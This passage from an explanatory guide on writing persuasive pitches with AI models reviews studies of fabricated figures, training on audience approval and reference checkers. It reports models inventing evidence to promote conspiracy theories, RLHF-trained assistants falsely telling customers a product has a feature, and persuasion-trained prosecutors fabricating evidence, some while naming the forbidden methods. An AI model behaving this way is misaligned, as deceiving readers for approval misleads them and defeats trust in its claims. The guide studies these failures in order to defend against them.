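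The number of figures is the easiest of these factors for a pitch writer to control. At a fixed error rate, a page with five figures has a quarter as many errors as a page with twenty. If the five are also the best known or best documented, the error rate should fall too.

### Whether false figures persuade better

Persuasion and inaccuracy rose together in this experiment. The false claims may have helped to persuade people, because a writer can make an invented statistic as striking as they like. If false figures do persuade better, honest writers are at a disadvantage. But the false claims may also have been a by-product of making so many claims, and true ones would have worked just as well.

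Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to make up evidence whenever that seemed likely to persuade better than the truth. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points. The persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all conditions in the experiment, the researchers also did not find that inaccurate claims were associated with more persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims.

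That favours the by-product explanation, but the test was weak. Under the information prompt, models in that study made about nine claims per conversation. An extra 2.5% of those amounts to about one more inaccurate claim for every four or five conversations in the fabrication group. Even if false claims were very persuasive, so few extra ones would barely have affected the results.

Anthropic had reached a different result in a test it published in April 2024. Several Claude models wrote arguments of about 250 words on 28 topics where few people have fixed opinions, such as rules for space exploration or AI companions. One prompt asked for a compelling case, one for the techniques of an expert persuasive writer and one for logical reasoning. The fourth, labelled "Deceptive", let the model make up facts, statistics and "credible" sources. People rated their support for a position from 1 to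 7 before and after reading one argument. Arguments written with the deceptive prompt were the most persuasive overall.

This is the closest of these experiments to a pitch or an op-ed, because people read a single finished text and couldn't question its author. But it doesn't show that the falsehoods persuaded them. Of the four prompts, only the deceptive one mentioned facts, statistics and sources, so its arguments probably contained more of them. A prompt that asked for the same amount of true evidence might have done equally well. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing their fabrication group with a prompt that already asked for plenty of evidence, and they found no advantage in making things up.

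So the two results may not conflict. Anything that looks like evidence persuades readers, and they mostly can't tell which figures are real. If that's right, permission to invent figures helps a writer who has none but adds little for one who already has them.

### Arguing for something false

Experiments on conspiracy theories fit this explanation. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. A model then argued for or against the theory, and the participants rated their confidence again. Nearly all the theories were false, with 91% scoring below 40 out of 100 when the researchers fact-checked them.

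The first three experiments used GPT-4o. The first used a version without its usual safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In both, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence, whichever side it was arguing. In the third, the researchers removed that permission and told the standard model to always use accurate and truthful arguments. "Inaccurate" here means a fact-check score below 40, a stricter test than Hackenburg and colleagues' cut-off of 50.

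| GPT-4o version and instruction | Belief after arguing for the theory | Inaccurate claims | Belief after arguing against it | Inaccurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, may invent evidence | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 | 11.8% |
| Standard, may invent evidence | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Standard, accurate claims only | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 | 4.0% |

When the model could invent evidence, it was about as good at spreading the theories as at refuting them. Participants thought its arguments for the theories were stronger than its arguments against them, and said they learned more new information from the arguments for. Instructing the model to be accurate cut its success in promoting the theories by about two-thirds but did not significantly change its success in refuting them.

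Part of that drop occurred because the model didn't try to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was told to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. In the remaining conversations, it still had only 64% of the effect that the standard model had when it could invent evidence, so invented evidence did seem to help in this setting.

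The standard model's results when arguing against the theories are more relevant to an ordinary pitch. It had the same permission to invent evidence, yet only 4.5% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 22.8% when it was promoting the theories. The simplest explanation is that the model seldom needed to invent anything when plenty of true evidence supported its case. An assistant with no data about Crumb is also short of true evidence, even though Crumb's pitch isn't a conspiracy theory.

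These experiments have weaknesses as a test of the instruction itself. The third removed the permission to invent and added the demand for accuracy at the same time, so it can't show how much the demand alone would achieve. Most people who ask for a pitch never give permission to invent. The researchers recruited participants separately for each experiment and didn't preregister the third, although they kept the design and analysis of the second.

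A model told to be accurate can still mislead in other ways. In each of the first three experiments, Costello and colleagues looked at the quarter of the pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, and belief in the theory still rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. The model had selected suggestive facts and left out the context, which Shi and colleagues would call pragmatic distortion.

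After the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a theory learned that the AI might have used false information, then had a second conversation that rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. A reader who discovers an invented figure in a pitch might likewise end up less convinced than if they had never read it. The parallel is loose, because the theories were false and the second conversation gave people good reasons to reject them.

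### Do later models behave the same way?

In their fourth experiment, in 2026, Costello and colleagues gave the prompts that allowed invention to four newer models. When they argued for the theories, these were the results:

| Model | Change in belief | Inaccurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

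GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory instead. The other three followed it, and their claims were much less accurate than GPT-4o's. Among those three, models that made fewer inaccurate claims changed belief more. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but there's no sign here that adding false claims makes an argument more convincing.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison between the information prompt and a plain request to persuade. Its first study, in August 2025, used Hackenburg and colleagues' exact wording, and its second, that November, tested newer models. The studies involved 19,145 people and covered the American minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. Neither found an overall advantage for the information prompt. In the second study,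 the information prompt made Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 somewhat more persuasive, but GPT-5 less so. GPT-5 raised the share of people on its side by 20 percentage points with the plain prompt and by only 11 with the information prompt.

Chen and colleagues also had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Heavier use of named sources and numbers had no detectable association with changes in opinion. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association. These correlations may not be causal, since a model may suggest a phone call because the other person already seems convinced. The study measured persuasion, not accuracy, so it can't show whether the information prompt still makes newer models less accurate.

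In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, asking for lots of statistics led to errors but also made the text more persuasive. With some newer models, it may lead to errors and make the text less persuasive, which weakens the case for asking.

Leaving "persuasive" out of the request may not change much. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations in which people asked five models for everyday information or advice. Only half of the conversations included an instruction to persuade, yet all but three of the 7,657 replies analysed used persuasive techniques. The most common was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 69% of replies. Among comments people had written on Reddit about the same questions, only 63% contained any persuasive technique. The study's definition of a persuasive technique is so broad that almost any reasoned explanation would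 count, and the researchers didn't check whether the evidence in the replies was true. Still, a writer who asks for a neutral summary may get one that argues a case.

All of these experiments except Anthropic's mainly tested conversations, and nearly all were about politics or conspiracy theories. A conversation gives a model several chances to add claims, and people can challenge it. A one-page pitch has room for fewer claims, so the total of 6.6 inaccurate claims doesn't carry over to it. The direction of the effect probably does, because the writer of a pitch is also asking for specific, impressive evidence that the model may not have.

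### What happens when someone asks for fabrication

Some people ask outright for made-up results. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a test of how 13 models respond. Alexander Alemi, an Anthropic researcher working in a personal capacity, and Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded the preprint server arXiv, wanted to know how easily people could use language models to write papers for arXiv. The requests ranged from an amateur's innocent question about where to post a theory of gravity to a plan to submit bad papers under a competitor's name.

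When the researchers asked only once, GPT-5 refused or redirected every request. But when they continued the conversation with simple replies such as "can you tell me more", every model eventually helped with at least some requests. In one instance, Grok-4 answered a request for a machine learning paper with made-up benchmark results by writing a fictional paper that included the fake data. All versions of Claude were among the most resistant, while Grok and early GPT models did worst.

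"Helped" is defined broadly here and includes giving information that would let someone commit the fraud themselves. A language model also did the judging, and Anthropic's own assistant, Claude Code, designed and ran most of the test. In a similar test with a stricter criterion, Anthropic counted how often a model produced something a person could actually use for fraud. Claude Opus 4.6 did so about 1% of the time, and Grok-3 more than 30%.

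That 1% is far lower than the 40.7% of claims that were inaccurate when Costello and colleagues told the same model to promote conspiracy theories. The two percentages measure different things, but they suggest that a model that recognises and refuses a request for academic fraud may still make up evidence when asked to win an argument. People who ask for a pitch seldom mention fabrication, so their request contains nothing for the model to refuse.

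### Wording the request

For Crumb, these results suggest giving the assistant the evidence, telling it to use no other figures, and telling it what to do when a figure is missing. The owner could paste in the notes from the trial and write:

> Write a one-page pitch for Crumb from the notes below. Use only numbers, studies, quotations and names from the notes, and no more than five numbers. If the argument needs a figure that isn't there, write FIGURE NEEDED and say what it should measure. Mention all four bakeries in the trial, including the one where waste rose. After the pitch, list each number with the line of the notes it came from.

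Some evidence supports supplying the material. When researchers gave models a list of references to choose from, at most 1.2% of the models' citations were to works not on the list. Tay reports that research tools that retrieve real papers and verify each citation with code almost never invent references, both in published studies and in Tay's own test of 100 references. An assistant working from Crumb's notes could still misread them.

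Supplying the notes may not be enough without an instruction to use only them. Li and Liu's retrained model added outside figures even when the text already contained amounts, and an ordinary assistant may do the same, though less often.

The best test of an instruction to be accurate is Costello and colleagues' third experiment. Each conversation contained about 12 checkable claims. When the model was promoting a theory, the number of inaccurate claims fell from roughly three per conversation to fewer than one with the instruction. The researchers also withdrew the permission to invent, so adding the instruction to a request that never gave such permission would probably reduce inaccurate claims by less.

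"Use only the notes" should work better for a pitch than "use only accurate figures", because a model can check its figures against the notes but often can't identify which of them are true. The owner can also check the result in a few minutes without knowing anything about the bakery trade.

Asking the model to write FIGURE NEEDED where it lacks a number is the least tested part of the request. This gives the model an acceptable alternative to guessing, which Kalai and colleagues found most benchmarks don't offer. But a draft with several marked gaps can still contain an invented number elsewhere. In Topaz and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half the time but still invented references.

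Limiting the pitch to five numbers follows from the arithmetic above. It's also sensible to leave out phrases such as "use surprising statistics" and "cite recent studies" unless the notes contain those statistics and studies, because such phrases closely resemble the information prompt. The sentence about the four bakeries guards against cherry-picking from the notes. The list at the end makes checking faster, but the assistant could get the list wrong too, so the owner still has to compare each number with the notes.

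Later requests can undo these limits. If the owner reads the first draft and types "make it punchier" or "add some market data", the assistant may invent a figure to comply. It's safer to repeat the limits with each revision, or to find the market data first and add it to the notes.

The owner may worry that a pitch written this way will lose to a competitor's pitch full of statistics. When GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories, with the facts supporting its case, requiring accuracy did not measurably reduce its persuasiveness. A true case with little evidence is harder to argue, and none of these experiments tested one. "Waste fell in three of the four bakeries that tried Crumb for a month" is less impressive than a national figure from a named institute. If the draft contains that sentence and four gaps, the owner can look for the missing figures, run a longer trial, or send a shorter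 pitch.

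## What happens when drafts are selected for winning an audience

Suppose the owner of Crumb asks for five versions of the pitch, emails each one to a few hundred bakeries and keeps the version that brings the most replies. Advertisers, charities and campaigns choose among drafts similarly, by clicks, donations or votes. These signals measure appeal. If readers like the version with an invented figure best, the owner will keep it, even though nobody asked for an invented figure.

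How much selection raises the risk depends on whether readers prefer drafts with invented figures. Suppose one draft in five contains an invented figure. With five drafts, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. The risk in the chosen draft would rise from 20% to 67% if readers always preferred a draft with an invented figure, and stay at 20% if they had no preference. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accuracy dropped slightly when a second model picked the replies, which suggests a small effect.

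A company can also go further and train its model on the winning drafts, so that later drafts resemble them.

### Training a model on the winners

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this kind of training on two small open models of about eight billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles.

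The model wrote two versions of a text for each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty readers, each with a short biography, such as that of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who chose between the two versions. The researchers kept the version that most readers preferred and trained the model to write more like it. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments on both versions. The trained and untrained models then wrote about a new set of 1,024 items for each task.

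For campaign statements and posts, El and Zou measured what they call disinformation. GPT-4o judged whether each text introduced any number or quantitative claim that the prompt did not contain. That is an unsupported figure, so the study measures this error directly. These are the shares of texts with at least one:

| Model and task | Untrained | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
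|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, social media posts | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media posts | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Qwen, campaign statements | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Llama, campaign statements | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |

In the paper's most striking result, Qwen's rate of disinformation in social media posts rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama's rate on the same task fell by 28.9%, even though its posts also became more popular with the simulated readers.

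The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% increase in disinformation, but the two figures come from different models. The gain in vote share is for Llama trained with comments, and the increase in disinformation is for Qwen trained without them. Qwen trained without comments gained 2.4 points in vote share.

The models were instructed to be truthful throughout. The prompt for posts asked for as many likes as possible "while staying faithful to the facts", and the other two prompts had similar wording. Because the untrained models had the same instructions, the study can't show whether such instructions help, only that they don't keep the rate steady once training rewards something else.

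### How far to trust the increases

With about 1,000 texts per model, two election rates could differ by roughly two percentage points by chance. Every election increase in the table is smaller than that.

El and Zou also repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. With this audience, the average change in election disinformation was zero. Qwen's posts still had more unsupported figures after training with comments (up from 2.70% to 4.79%), but slightly fewer after training on the winners alone. Before any audience feedback, Qwen had scored 1.66% in the first experiment and 2.70% in this one, which gives an idea of how noisy the measurements are. The only increase in unsupported figures that is clear with both audiences is Qwen's on social media after training with comments.

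The grader, GPT-4o, is another source of error. Human annotators agreed with it on 18 of 20 campaign statements and 18 of 20 posts. When only a few texts in a hundred contain an added figure, even a small error rate can shift the result a lot, and 20 texts are too few to measure that error rate.

An added figure may also be true. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model's post gave 80. Death tolls often rise after the first reports, so 80 could be right. But the article was the model's only source, and someone checking the post against it would have to reject the number.

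The added figures can't explain most of Qwen's gain with readers. After training with comments, its posts won 57.5% of their contests against the untrained model, 7.5 points more than an even split. Even if every post with an added figure had won because of it, and would otherwise have won half the time, the figures would account for only about 2.4 of those points. The rest must come from style, emphasis or something else the readers liked.

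El and Zou also showed 38 people pairs of sales pitches for 49 products, one by the untrained Llama and the other by the version trained with comments. They chose the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925 (56.2%), close to its success rate with simulated readers. GPT-4o had flagged only 2.60% of the trained model's pitches as misrepresenting the product, up from 2.28% before training. At that rate, about one of the 49 pitches would have been misleading. So here too, the model had learned to write pitches that people prefer, and could have done so almost entirely without misrepresentation. Nobody ran the same test on the posts or campaign statements, where the study counted unsupported figures.

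### Which readers do the choosing

Whether an audience rewards weak evidence depends partly on who is in it. In *Search Arena* (2025), people compared answers from search-equipped models and preferred those with more citations. Irrelevant citations helped an answer nearly as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). A draft chosen by such readers could easily have citations that don't support its claims.

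Readers of research answers seem more careful. *SciArena* (2025), which collected votes on answers about scientific literature, found that voters clearly preferred citations that were relevant and attached to the right claim. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges of research answers preferred fewer citations and marked down answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. The owner of Crumb might therefore get a more truthful draft by asking three people who know the bakery trade than by counting clicks from three hundred people who don't.

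Asking an AI assistant which draft is most persuasive is quicker still, but less reliable. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgments of arguments with whether the arguments had changed people's minds, and found only slight agreement. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and less to novelty and emotion. A named institute and a decimal point are signs of credibility, so an AI judge may give extra weight to the 23.4% in Crumb's first draft.

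Selection by real audiences already happens on a large scale. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model called AdLlama to rewrite advertisers' text. Meta used about seven million pairs of ads that differed only in their wording to train a scoring model to predict which ad in each pair got more clicks per view. It then trained AdLlama to write text that scored well. In a ten-week test with 34,849 American advertisers in 2024, the click rate was about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with a model trained to imitate good ads, a relative increase of 6.7%.

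Jiang and colleagues report clicks and how much advertisers used the tool, but not whether the ads were accurate, so the test can't show whether the extra clicks came with more false claims. They noticed that training for too long made the text irrelevant or repetitive, so they chose an earlier version of the model. Advertisers had to select each AI-written text before it could run, which gave them a chance to catch false claims about their own products, though they would be less likely to catch an invented market statistic.

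### Training on approval

People who never run a click test may still be using a model that learned from an audience. Developers commonly train assistants on human ratings, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), and raters often favour confident answers.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied this in a simulated online shop. A customer wanted a particular feature, such as a quick-start button on a microwave, and asked an assistant which of three products had it. The assistant could see product information that the customer couldn't. For the cheapest product, the researchers varied whether this information said that the feature was present, said that it was absent, or left it out. They ran 1,200 scenarios in each condition, with models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction. The table gives the share of scenarios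 in which Llama-3-8b told the customer that the cheapest product had the feature:

| Product information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The middle row is closest to a pitch with a missing figure. The assistant told the customer that it didn't know in 62.3% of cases before the training, but in only 9.7% afterwards. An older model, Llama-2-7b, changed similarly. Meanwhile, the share of answers that received the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

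To find out whether the training had confused the model, Liang and colleagues asked it separately whether the product had the feature, and took the probability it gave to "yes" as its internal belief. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index", 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between that belief and the model's claims to customers. The index is 0 when the claims follow the beliefs perfectly or reverse them perfectly, as a consistent liar's would, and 1 when the two are uncorrelated. It rose by 0.285 after training. The model still had much of the relevant information, but its answers to customers depended less on it.

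The shop is an extreme case, because the training rewarded little except a satisfied customer and the customer couldn't check anything. Unverified claims rose by 55.6% there, but by only about 9.4% in a broader test of 100 kinds of assistant and 4.2% on political questions. The models were small and are now old, and another model did the grading. People often disagreed about what counted as an unverified claim, although the grader matched their majority verdict in 90% of 30 sampled cases. The 84.5% is therefore weak evidence of how often a current commercial assistant would fill such a gap, since its developers also train it for accuracy. The study is better evidence of the direction in which training for approval shifts a model's behavior when no other training counteracts it.

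Delaying the rating may help. In *RLHS* (2025), several of the same researchers showed raters a simulation of what happened after the advice, such as whether a purchase worked out. Models trained on these later ratings served users better than models trained on immediate ones, and satisfaction stayed high. A charity could similarly judge an appeal by whether donors give again the next year, since by then some may have looked into its claims.

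### When the reward is a changed mind

A test from October 2026 comes closer to persuasive writing. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models act as prosecutors in criminal cases heard at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, three turns to argue, and an instruction to "be honest about what you present". A simulated juror reported the probability of guilt after each turn. Training rewarded the prosecutor mainly for raising that probability and slightly for using the right format.

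With a stubborn juror, who began at 10%, the models fabricated about one claim per case before training and more than six after 100 training steps. A claim counted as fabricated if it introduced a specific fact, such as a witness, document, date or number, that was not in the evidence. For example, one trained prosecutor cited surveillance video from a public house. The trained 4-billion-parameter model fabricated something in nearly all cases with the stubborn juror and in 73% of cases with a neutral juror, who began at 50%.

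Fabrication was associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but so were honest methods such as logical argument. The setting also favoured fabrication more than most real audiences would, because the juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. A sceptical investor would not assume this, though a donor reading a charity's appeal might.

Wei and colleagues then tried several remedies:

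- **Listing the forbidden methods in the prompt.** This helped a little at first, but the effect faded during training. Some models named the forbidden methods in their reasoning and used them anyway.
- **Teaching the model to recognise fabrications.** It became nearly perfect at spotting them, yet used about as many misleading or coercive methods as before.
- **Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each such method used.** This cut their number by more than half. The models still became more persuasive, but only by about a quarter.

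Recognising a fabrication made little difference when winning still depended only on the juror. Models without the extra lessons became worse at recognising their own fabrications as training went on, and they made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the argument than when asked separately. Asking an assistant in a fresh conversation whether its figures are real is therefore safer than asking "are you sure?" at the end of the drafting session, though neither replaces comparing the draft with its sources.

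### Check first, then compare appeal

The penalty subtracted 0.3 for each forbidden method, so a fabrication that raised the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points still raised the score. Any score that adds accuracy and appeal together has the same problem, because enough appeal can outweigh an invented figure. It is safer for a pitch writer to drop every draft that fails a source check, then ask which of the remaining drafts people prefer.

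For Crumb, the owner would compare the numbers, names and quotations in all five drafts with the notes from the trial. A draft with an unsupported figure is either dropped or competes with that figure removed. If no draft passes, there is no winner yet. The check has to come before any test on real readers, because emailing a draft to a few hundred bakeries already publishes its claims.

No check catches everything. Suppose again that one draft in five contains an invented figure, and that the check finds 90% of those drafts. Each draft then has a 2% chance of containing an invented figure and passing. With five drafts, the chance that at least one such draft passes is about 10%. Even if readers always preferred that draft, the risk of choosing a draft with an invented figure would be 10%, compared with 67% without the check. With 50 drafts, the risk rises to 64%. Generating dozens of versions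 and letting an audience choose can undo most of the check's benefit, so it makes sense to compare only a few and to check the winner a second time, more slowly.

An organisation that gives its assistant last year's most successful appeals to imitate should also check them first, or the assistant may copy any invented figures along with the style.

When a small sender finds that one draft is more popular than another, the difference is often luck. A test needs roughly 120,000 views of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one AdLlama made, between click rates of 3.1% and 3.3%. If Crumb emails each draft to 300 bakeries and one gets 12 replies while another gets nine, the owner has learned almost nothing about which is better, and can discard the one with the unsupported figure without much regret, even if it got more replies.

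## Checking that cited sources exist

The quickest way to check a cited work is to see whether it exists. If a draft cites a nonexistent report, a reviewer can reject the draft before checking its numbers. A real source may still not support the claim, and checking that takes longer. Programs called *reference checkers* can do part of this work by looking up each cited work in bibliographic databases. They catch many fakes but also flag many genuine sources, so a person has to make the final decision.

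### The order of work

1. List every work the draft cites, including any it mentions only in passing, such as "a 2023 report by the Northfield Food Institute".
2. Open every DOI and web link.
3. Compare the title, authors, year and journal or publisher on the page that opens with the details in the draft.
4. Search for the exact title in several databases, such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. For anything other than a research paper, search the publisher's own website too.
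5. Settle by hand whatever is missing or doesn't match.

Mistakes in extracting a paper's references can spoil a check of whether the cited sources exist. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, re-examined an earlier version of the same study, which had reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. None of the 939 references that the first version called phantoms was fabricated. The software had read the papers as PDFs and often copied stray text onto the end of a DOI, so the DOI didn't work. It had also found no references in 16 of the papers. When İlter used the papers' source files instead, 13 of 9,012 checkable references (0.14%) were fabrications, and nine of those were in papers where the first attempt had found nothing.

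Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, gave a checker called Hallucinator the same references in PDFs and as BibTeX entries. It wrongly flagged 17% of the genuine references from the PDFs, but only 3% from BibTeX. It is therefore better to check references from the original document or a reference file, when available, than from a PDF.

An entry in a reference manager such as Zotero or Mendeley is no evidence that a work exists. Abbonato (2026) points out in *CheckIfExist* that these programs store whatever details someone enters without verifying them.

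### Why a working DOI is not enough

A publisher's DOIs tend to follow a pattern, and a model trained on many of them can generate a new one in the right form. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), the Nature feature that reported Cabanac's case, examines one AI-generated reference to a psychology review. The first author does publish on the subject, the co-authors have worked with that author, and the volume number fits the year. The DOI begins like others from the same journal but does not resolve.

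An invented or mistyped DOI can belong to another paper. Russinovich's *RefChecker*, the documentation for a reference checker of the same name, shows a reference to a well-known paper on image recognition with a DOI ending in 91 instead of 90. DOIs for papers from one conference often run in sequence, so a DOI with one wrong digit can lead to another paper from the same conference. Someone who checks only that the link works would miss the error.

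A reference with a correct DOI can still name the wrong authors. Denny and colleagues found one that had the title, conference and DOI of a real 2023 paper but named three prominent researchers who had not written it. Of the 30 hallucinated references they confirmed, 13 seemed to be complete inventions and 17 attached false details to a real title. All 17 had at least one made-up author, and seven also had at least one correct author. Comparing the whole author list is therefore worthwhile, because the first name may be right and the others invented. Software is not yet good at this. Nine of İlter's 13 fakes attached invented authors to the subject of a real work, and automated author comparison flagged only two of them.

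Small differences between a citation and the published record usually don't mean the source was invented. A paper may appear online one year and in a journal the next, sometimes with a slightly different title. In Tay's test of 100 references from AI research tools, a checker found minor errors of this sort in 14, mostly in the year or journal. It flagged another seven as suspicious, but all seven were real works. Some had no DOI, and one was missing a word from its title, turning "Cite Unseen" into "Unseen".

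### Real sources that the databases lack

No database covers everything. Crossref has records for over 140 million works, but only those with DOIs, and Abbonato notes that it may lack preprints, regional journals and older publications. Zhao and colleagues used Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex together to match 95.1% of the references in the scientific papers they studied. Most of the rest were real, so about two references in a list of 40 research references might be missing from both databases.

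The gap is much wider for persuasive writing. A charity's appeal might cite a government report, a newspaper investigation and another charity's survey, none of which has a DOI. A checker that searches only scholarly databases could flag all three even though they exist. Databases can also lose references to government reports and books. *OpenAlex* (2025), a study of the OpenAlex database, describes a document whose entry had lost three references to US Department of Education publications and one to a book, although the database had indexed all four works.

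Checkers can also misread an organisation's name. An example in RefChecker's documentation marks "Llama guard", by "M. A. Research", as a likely fabrication. Llama Guard is a real safety model from Meta, and "M. A. Research" looks like Meta AI Research, abbreviated as if it were a person's name. A pitch that cites research by companies and institutes could trigger the same mistake.

The opposite error is to match a news story to a research paper with a similar title. Denny and colleagues had to discard 450 of 1,278 automatically selected references because the software had matched them to the wrong work. Many of the discarded references were to blog posts, news articles or papers from other publishers.

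Li, Lin and Ma's checker sends blog posts, forum threads and similar sources straight to a person, and they left these sources out of their main test. The design is sensible, but it means their accuracy figures don't cover many of the sources a pitch relies on.

The best place to look for these sources is usually wherever the publisher would keep them. An institute normally lists its reports on its website, and the Wayback Machine may have a copy of one that has since disappeared. A newspaper has its own archive, and a library catalogue will list most books. Some checkers have started to handle these sources too. According to PyPI's *HaRC* page, HaRC looks up books in the Open Library catalogue and tests whether a web link works and leads to a page with the right title.

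Finding a title in a database also does not prove that the work exists. Tay warns that databases gather some records automatically and could take in fake papers or references. Opening the work itself is safer than relying on a search result that mentions it.

### How the checkers match records

A reference checker separates the reference list into entries, splits each entry into fields such as title, authors and year, and compares these fields with database records. Checkers differ mainly in how they make the comparison.

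HalluCiteChecker, which Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCiteChecker*, describe, compares only titles. It uses a similarity score based on the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer title)

A score of 0.9 or more counts as a match. "Bakery Waste Survey 2022" and "Bakery Waste Survey 2023" differ by one character in 24, so they score 0.96 and would match, although they could be different reports with different figures. A real title with invented authors would also pass. By default the tool searches three collections, which mostly cover computing, language technology, physics and mathematics, so it would flag most genuine papers on nutrition or housing. It does run offline, so nobody has to upload a confidential draft.

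Abbonato's tool, CheckIfExist, searches Crossref first, then Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex if it finds no good match. If a reference's title matches but its authors don't, its score out of 100 is the title similarity minus half the shortfall in author similarity. A perfect title match with entirely wrong authors therefore scores 50, and the tool deducts more points for each name that seems invented. It treats any capitalised word it can't identify as a possible fake author, so the name of a city or publisher could presumably lower a genuine reference's score.

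RefChecker first uses fixed rules to flag references that are missing from the databases, have a DOI belonging to another paper, have a broken link, or share fewer than 60% of their authors with the real work. A language model then searches the web for each flagged reference and rates it as a likely, uncertain or unlikely fabrication. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports that this cost about four cents a paper in one large scan.

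AI helps most with the web search in the second stage, because the search can find a report on an institute's website that no scholarly database has indexed. Li, Lin and Ma's checker uses a similar search, and its results became substantially worse when they removed the search.

### Five tools on the same references

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five openly available checkers on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33.

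| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Genuine references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem but wrongly flagged half of the genuine references. HalluCiteChecker raised fewer false alarms but missed nearly half of the problems, which is unsurprising because it ignores authors and DOIs. HalRef did worst on genuine references. It is designed for PDFs in the layout of one group of language-technology conferences, which may explain some of its errors.

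The test is small, and 26 of the 33 problems came from a single document. With only 71 genuine references, sampling error alone means RefChecker's true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 62%. Badalova and Mayr also counted a wrong DOI, journal or publication status as a problem, so 32 out of 33 is not the detection rate for fabricated citations alone.

### What a flag means in a list of 40

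Suppose an editor runs RefChecker on a research summary with 40 references, two of them fake. At the rates in this test, the tool would flag about 1.9 of the fakes (2 × 32/33) and about 19 of the genuine references (38 × 36/71), so only about one flag in eleven would be correct. An editor who deleted every flagged reference would remove both fakes and about half of the genuine sources.

In Badalova and Mayr's test, nearly half of RefChecker's flags (32 of 68) were right. The tool does worse on the editor's list because fakes are much rarer there, so a larger share of its flags fall on genuine references. If the references came straight from a model that fabricates a fifth of them, as GPT-4o did in the test by Linardon and colleagues, eight of the 40 would be fake and about a third of the flags would be right.

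RefChecker would still let the editor concentrate on about 21 of the 40 references, because there would be only a 6% chance that either fake was among the 19 or so that passed. HalluCiteChecker would flag only about 12, but its flags would be right no more often than RefChecker's, and there would be a 70% chance that it had missed at least one fake.

The results also depend on which warnings count as flags. Badalova and Mayr don't separate RefChecker's minor warnings from its verdict that a reference is a likely fabrication. When Russinovich and colleagues used the tool to scan papers from four computing conferences, they counted only works that don't exist and author lists that are substantially wrong, which usually made up less than 1% of references. The likely-fabrication verdict therefore can't be flagging anywhere near half of all genuine references, at least in academic papers. It may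 miss more fakes, but the scan can't show how many, because nobody knows how many fakes those papers contained. It makes sense to check the references marked as likely fabrications first and then work through the rest.

### Larger tests and commercial checkers

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, ran a much larger test on references from real manuscripts and scholarly records. After checking them by hand, they classed 2,889 as genuine and 467 as fake, which again included some real works with wrong details. They compared general-purpose AI models, the commercial checker GPTZero and a checker of their own:

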